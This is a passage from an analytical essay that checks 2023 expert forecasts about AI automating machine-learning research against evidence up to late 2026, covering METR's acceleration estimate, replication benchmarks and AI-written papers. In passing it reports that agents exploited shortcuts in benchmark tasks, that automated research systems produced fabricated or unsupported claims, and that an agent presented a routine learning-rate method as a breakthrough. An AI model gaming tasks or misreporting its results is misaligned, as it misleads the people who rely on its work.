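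METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including all developers' models gave 1.4.

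Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives about the same number. The estimate is consistent with Anthropic's August statement that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

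Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up by much more than this. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training, and AI mostly speeds up the work on algorithms. To double total progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast if they normally supply half of it, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra then allows for good ideas getting harder to find and estimates a roughly tenfold speedup, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

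The agreement between those two numbers is weaker support than it seems, because METR's survey found that people's estimates of speed were well above their estimates of value. The square-root model is also a guess. Even a tenfold speed-up wouldn't show that agents work alone, since researchers may still be giving them instructions all day. But a speed-up that large does make it hard to believe that these labs' systems can't do a routine fine-tuning job.

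### Forecasts made after 2023

Other groups have forecast the same kind of work since the 2023 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted that AI would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, in 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the panel's survey closed. In its June 2026 round, the panel also forecast METR's time horizon, but those forecasts are too recent to judge. Forecasters surveyed by AI Digest were about right on benchmark scores for 2025. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed a range of AI forecasts and found that most had underestimated how fast AI would progress.

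These assessments probably differ mainly because they cover different periods. AI Digest's forecasters were looking one year ahead, and over a year even a wrong growth rate causes only a limited error. Their year was also mostly over by October 2025, when the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic began, while Todd was writing a year into that acceleration. The type of question also matters, because a benchmark that models nearly always fail offers little trend to extrapolate, and one new model can change the results substantially, as GPT-5.2 did.

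Specialists who follow the field closely also underestimated the pace of progress in 2026. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all moved to 2027 their forecasts of when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. A year earlier, METR had said in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) that agents might match people on months-long research projects in under a decade if trends held.

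The new forecasts could be an overreaction, since they rest heavily on one report with most of its best evidence removed. The older forecasting errors are better established, and they suggest that whatever led the 2023 respondents to predict progress that was too slow also affected people much closer to the work.

### Verdict on fine-tuning

Agents could do this task by late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, met its literal wording by raising the base models' average on GSM8K from 20.4% to 30.9%, but this is a weak success because a better prompt alone would have given 45%. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had a more convincing result. The models it trained averaged 61.7% on BFCL, while no prompt that Rank and colleagues tried got the untrained models above 2%. Results varied a lot between runs, but the survey's task didn't require reliability.

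The survey's definition allows a lab a year of work, so the earliest date with good support is late 2024, more than three years before the 2028 forecast. The true date may well be earlier, because the basic recipe was already standard in 2023 and a lab could have built a system just for this job, but no test from that time confirms this.

PostTrainBench gave its agents more than a single sentence to start from, including rules against cheating and a script for measuring the score. This is a minor objection, because a lab could build both into the agent. The survey's task requires only an improvement, but someone who thinks it implies a model as good as the developer's own would reach a different verdict, because agents on average still fall short of that as of November 2026.

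## Replicating and writing machine-learning papers

Researchers rarely have a running score to check, as they do when fine-tuning a model. Someone replicating a paper has to fill in details missing from it, and someone writing a new one has to persuade reviewers that the work was worth doing. Respondents expected AI to be able to do these two tasks much later than the others, with replication in about 2035 and writing a new paper in about 2042.

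### The standard for a replication

Grace and colleagues' survey uses the ML Reproducibility Challenge as its standard and links to the 2022 edition. Participants in the Challenge picked a recent paper from a leading conference or journal, tested its central claims and wrote a report for peer review. Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues (2023) explain in *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* that participants could test only some of the claims if the project was complex, and that they could reuse the original authors' code, though the organizers encouraged them to do more than rerun it. Most participants were students doing the work for a course. Reviewers accepted 45 of the 74 reports.

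The Challenge has become more demanding since then. For 2026, NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires authors to get their report accepted by the journal TMLR first. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* favour reports with lessons that apply beyond the paper being replicated, and say that a paper written by current AI with little or no human involvement is unlikely to qualify. Respondents in 2023 can't have had these requirements in mind, so the 2022 rules are the fairer test.

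### Rerunning the authors' code

Rerunning a study with the original code is much easier than rebuilding it from the paper. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests the easier job with 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In the hardest version, the agent gets the code, the data and a readme file, and has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results.

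In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% on this version and GPT-5 scored 26.7%, both using CORE-Bench's own agent software. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later found 15 faulty tasks and 20 that agents could solve by a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in a corrected set. Better models explain only part of the rise. GPT-5 scored 84.6% on the corrected set when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software, so it could probably have done most of this work in 2025.

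The agents were bad at judging their own success. Five of them passed 93% of their runs but on average gave themselves a 32% chance of having passed. That would be a handicap in the Challenge, which requires a report on whether a claim held up.

### Rebuilding a study from the paper

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests the harder job. It gave agents 20 papers from ICML 2024, along with clarifications from the papers' authors, but barred them from looking at the authors' code. An agent has to write all the code itself, plus a script that runs the experiments. The graders run this script on a fresh machine so the agent can't simply type in the right numbers.

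Each paper has a rubric in the form of a tree, which one of the paper's authors helped to write. The trunk is the whole replication, the branches are its main parts, and the leaves are small requirements that a submission either passes (1) or fails (0). There are 8,316 leaves in total. Some ask whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the result matches the paper's. Every leaf and branch has a weight for its importance, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it:

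S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

For example, suppose a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a side experiment with weight 1. The main experiment has leaves for correct code (weight 1), code that runs (weight 1) and a matching result (weight 2). An agent whose code is correct and runs but gives the wrong result scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 on the main experiment. If it also gets the side experiment completely right, its total is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4 = 62.5%, even though it failed to reproduce the paper's main result.

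In the first results, from April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Most of the models often ended their runs early with a message that they had finished or were stuck. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps, o1's score rose to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 16.1%.

The human baseline came from eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first, but it mostly stopped improving after an hour, and people overtook it after about a day.

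The newest score on LLM Stats' *PaperBench Leaderboard* is 63.5%, for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. It may come from a much easier version of the benchmark that grades the code without running it. o1 scored 43.4% on that version, so the new score doesn't show that Kimi K2.5 has overtaken the human experts.

### Can an AI grader be trusted?

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one submission, so PaperBench uses a language model as the grader, which agreed with human graders on 83% of individual requirements. If its mistakes were spread evenly, a submission that met none of the requirements would still score about 17%. But o3-mini averaged only 2.6%, so the grader must make most of its mistakes on submissions that contain some plausible work, and today's agents produce far more plausible work than the agents of 2025 did. Random mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of requirements, but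 a grader that is too lenient would inflate every score.

Even with a perfect grader, it would be unclear whether a score of 60% amounts to a replication. The 2022 Challenge was more lenient than PaperBench in some ways, since it allowed the authors' code and accepted work on part of a paper. But a report that reproduced none of the paper's results because the replication code was wrong would have been of little use to reviewers, however many leaves it passed. For the survey's task, how often an agent recovers a paper's central result is a more useful measure than its score.

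### Recovering the central result

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured this on 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper, they chose one number in advance from the cheapest experiment that supports the central claim. The agents had to reach that number within a set tolerance, working alone and with one attempt per paper.

| What the original authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
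|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then run the experiment | 27% |
| No code, but the data is public | Write the code as well | 15% |

The best agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 27 of the 100 papers. A language model also graded these runs, using their logs and ignoring the agent's own report of success. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of people who graded the same runs (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the successes are probably grading errors, but it is very unlikely that all are.

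None of the four models in the study was among the strongest available, so the rates underestimate what AI could do in September 2026. The agents also gave up early, like those of 2025. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing budget. People seem to do better than the agents when working without the authors' code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers this way. The comparison is loose, because the papers were different and the agents had only one try.

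In a much larger exercise in the summer of 2026, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face asked coding agents to test the major claims of papers from that year's ICML, even where no code was available. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants covered 2,226 papers in 19 days. The automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and a full reproduction in 266, or 12%. The Challenge of 2022 allowed work on part of a paper, so the 51% is arguably the more relevant figure. But participants could steer their agents, and Hugging Face offered a prize for the best reproduction with a human in the loop. Different teams also reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

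*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reports more encouraging results, but it covers only four papers, and the values the agent reproduced varied from run to run.

Training also helps. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model to reproduce single figures from papers, with GPT-5.5 writing its code. Each attempt had one hour on a seventh of a graphics processor, so the agent usually had to design a smaller version of the experiment. On papers from fields outside its training, the trained model beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of tasks. The improvement was modest, but it took only 242 training tasks, and a leading lab could build far more.

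### Verdict on replicating a paper

Agents could replicate machine-learning papers by September 2026 at the latest. They recovered the central result of many recent conference papers without help, including a few that had no existing code. Allowing for a year of work by a lab, replication was feasible by about September 2025, ten years earlier than forecast.

The evidence falls short of the survey's wording because none of these agents' reports went through the Challenge's peer review. Salunkhe and colleagues also told the agents which result to aim for, while a participant in the Challenge had to work that out. Neither gap seems large, because identifying a paper's central claim is easy compared with reproducing it, and the reports that reviewers accepted in 2022 were largely student coursework. Someone who takes "replicate the study" to mean rebuilding every experiment in the paper from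 scratch would have good reason to wait for better results.

### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

Running a new study is a longer job. The best-known system for it is the AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, which goes from an idea to a finished manuscript:

1. A language model proposes ideas for experiments and searches the literature to drop those that others have already tried.
2. It writes the code. The first version, from 2024, started from a working program that people had written for each topic. The second, from 2025, writes its own.
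3. It runs the experiments. The second version tries many variants in parallel, repairs the ones that crash and builds on the most promising.
4. It plots the results and writes the paper, including the references.
5. Another model reviews the paper as a conference reviewer would.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) used GPT-4o to review papers, combining five reviews of each. The result matched the real decision on 70% of 500 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022, and on about 65% when the accepted and rejected groups were weighted equally. The paper calls this accuracy human-level, though random guessing would score 50%.

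Sakana's researchers then chose three papers from a larger batch that the second version had written, and submitted them to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop. The reviewers turned down two, but the third was good enough for acceptance, according to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025). It got scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), Sakana withdrew it, as it had planned to do with any AI-written paper, and the organizers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise.

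Getting a paper into a workshop is much easier than getting it into the conference the workshop belongs to. Workshops take shorter and more preliminary work and often accept most submissions, while the leading conferences accept roughly a quarter to a third. This workshop's organizers were also looking for negative results, and the paper reported an idea that hadn't worked. Sakana's own researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

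### Papers at main conferences

Some papers have since got further, but with more human help. In May 2025 the start-up Intology announced that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main programme. People prepared the figures and tidied the formatting. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a paper on training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual method. That paper became a main-conference talk at ALIFE 2026, an artificial-life conference that is not one of the leading machine-learning venues. Researchers checked and edited the paper thoroughly, and they stress that they wrote it with the system as a tool.

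Agents working alone did badly in a direct test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had agents work on the subjects of two existing papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' write-ups on a conference scale from 1 to 6. One write-up got a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject"). Both reviewers complained of poorly motivated experiments, a lack of novelty and nearly unreadable prose. One of them, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Two papers are a tiny sample, and people who know a subject that well may be harsher than the average reviewer, but neither score was close to acceptance.

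*Automating ML for Science* (2026) found related weaknesses in October 2026. Claude Code repeatedly presented a standard way of adjusting the learning rate as a creative breakthrough. Agents left processors idle, and after an early success they often spent the rest of the run making small changes to what had worked. The survey's task supplies the research question, which avoids some of these problems, but the agent still has to choose worthwhile experiments.

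### Is passing peer review good evidence?

Peer reviewers seldom rerun experiments, so a paper can pass review with wrong or invented results. Salunkhe and colleagues describe MLReplicate, a benchmark of 45 manuscripts from six automated research systems. An AI reviewer accepted ten of them, and 59% of the human reviews of those ten pointed out fabricated or unsupported claims. AI reviewers are also too generous. In another study that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, AI reviewers gave AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8.

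Human selection is a weaker objection. Choosing the best of many finished papers doesn't change their contents, so it doesn't break the autonomy condition, and the survey didn't require reliability. If an agent's papers each had a 5% chance of acceptance, at least one in a batch of 50 would be accepted 92% of the time. But with odds that low, many of the acceptances would be reviewers' mistakes, and a bad paper accepted by mistake isn't "of a quality that could be accepted", as the survey requires. Editing by people is a more serious objection, because even small edits plainly break the autonomy condition.

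### Verdict on running a study and writing it up

No published result here shows an AI doing this task as the survey worded it. A system working alone produced the workshop paper, but that paper met a lower standard, and the papers at main conferences had human help. The earliest date with reasonable support is late 2026, based on a judgement rather than a demonstration that a leading lab could now succeed within a year. That would still be about 16 years earlier than the forecast.

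The case for that judgement is that the lab would need only one good paper, on a question someone else had chosen, and could train a model for the purpose and let it try many times. Agents can already do much of the experimental work, as the replication results show, and the workshop paper came from models that are well out of date. The case against is that the failures of 2026 were mostly in judging what is new and what the evidence supports. These are harder to fix by training than faulty code because there is no reliable score to train on. Someone who accepts light editing by people and counts ACL as a machine-learning conference could put the date in 2025 or earlier.
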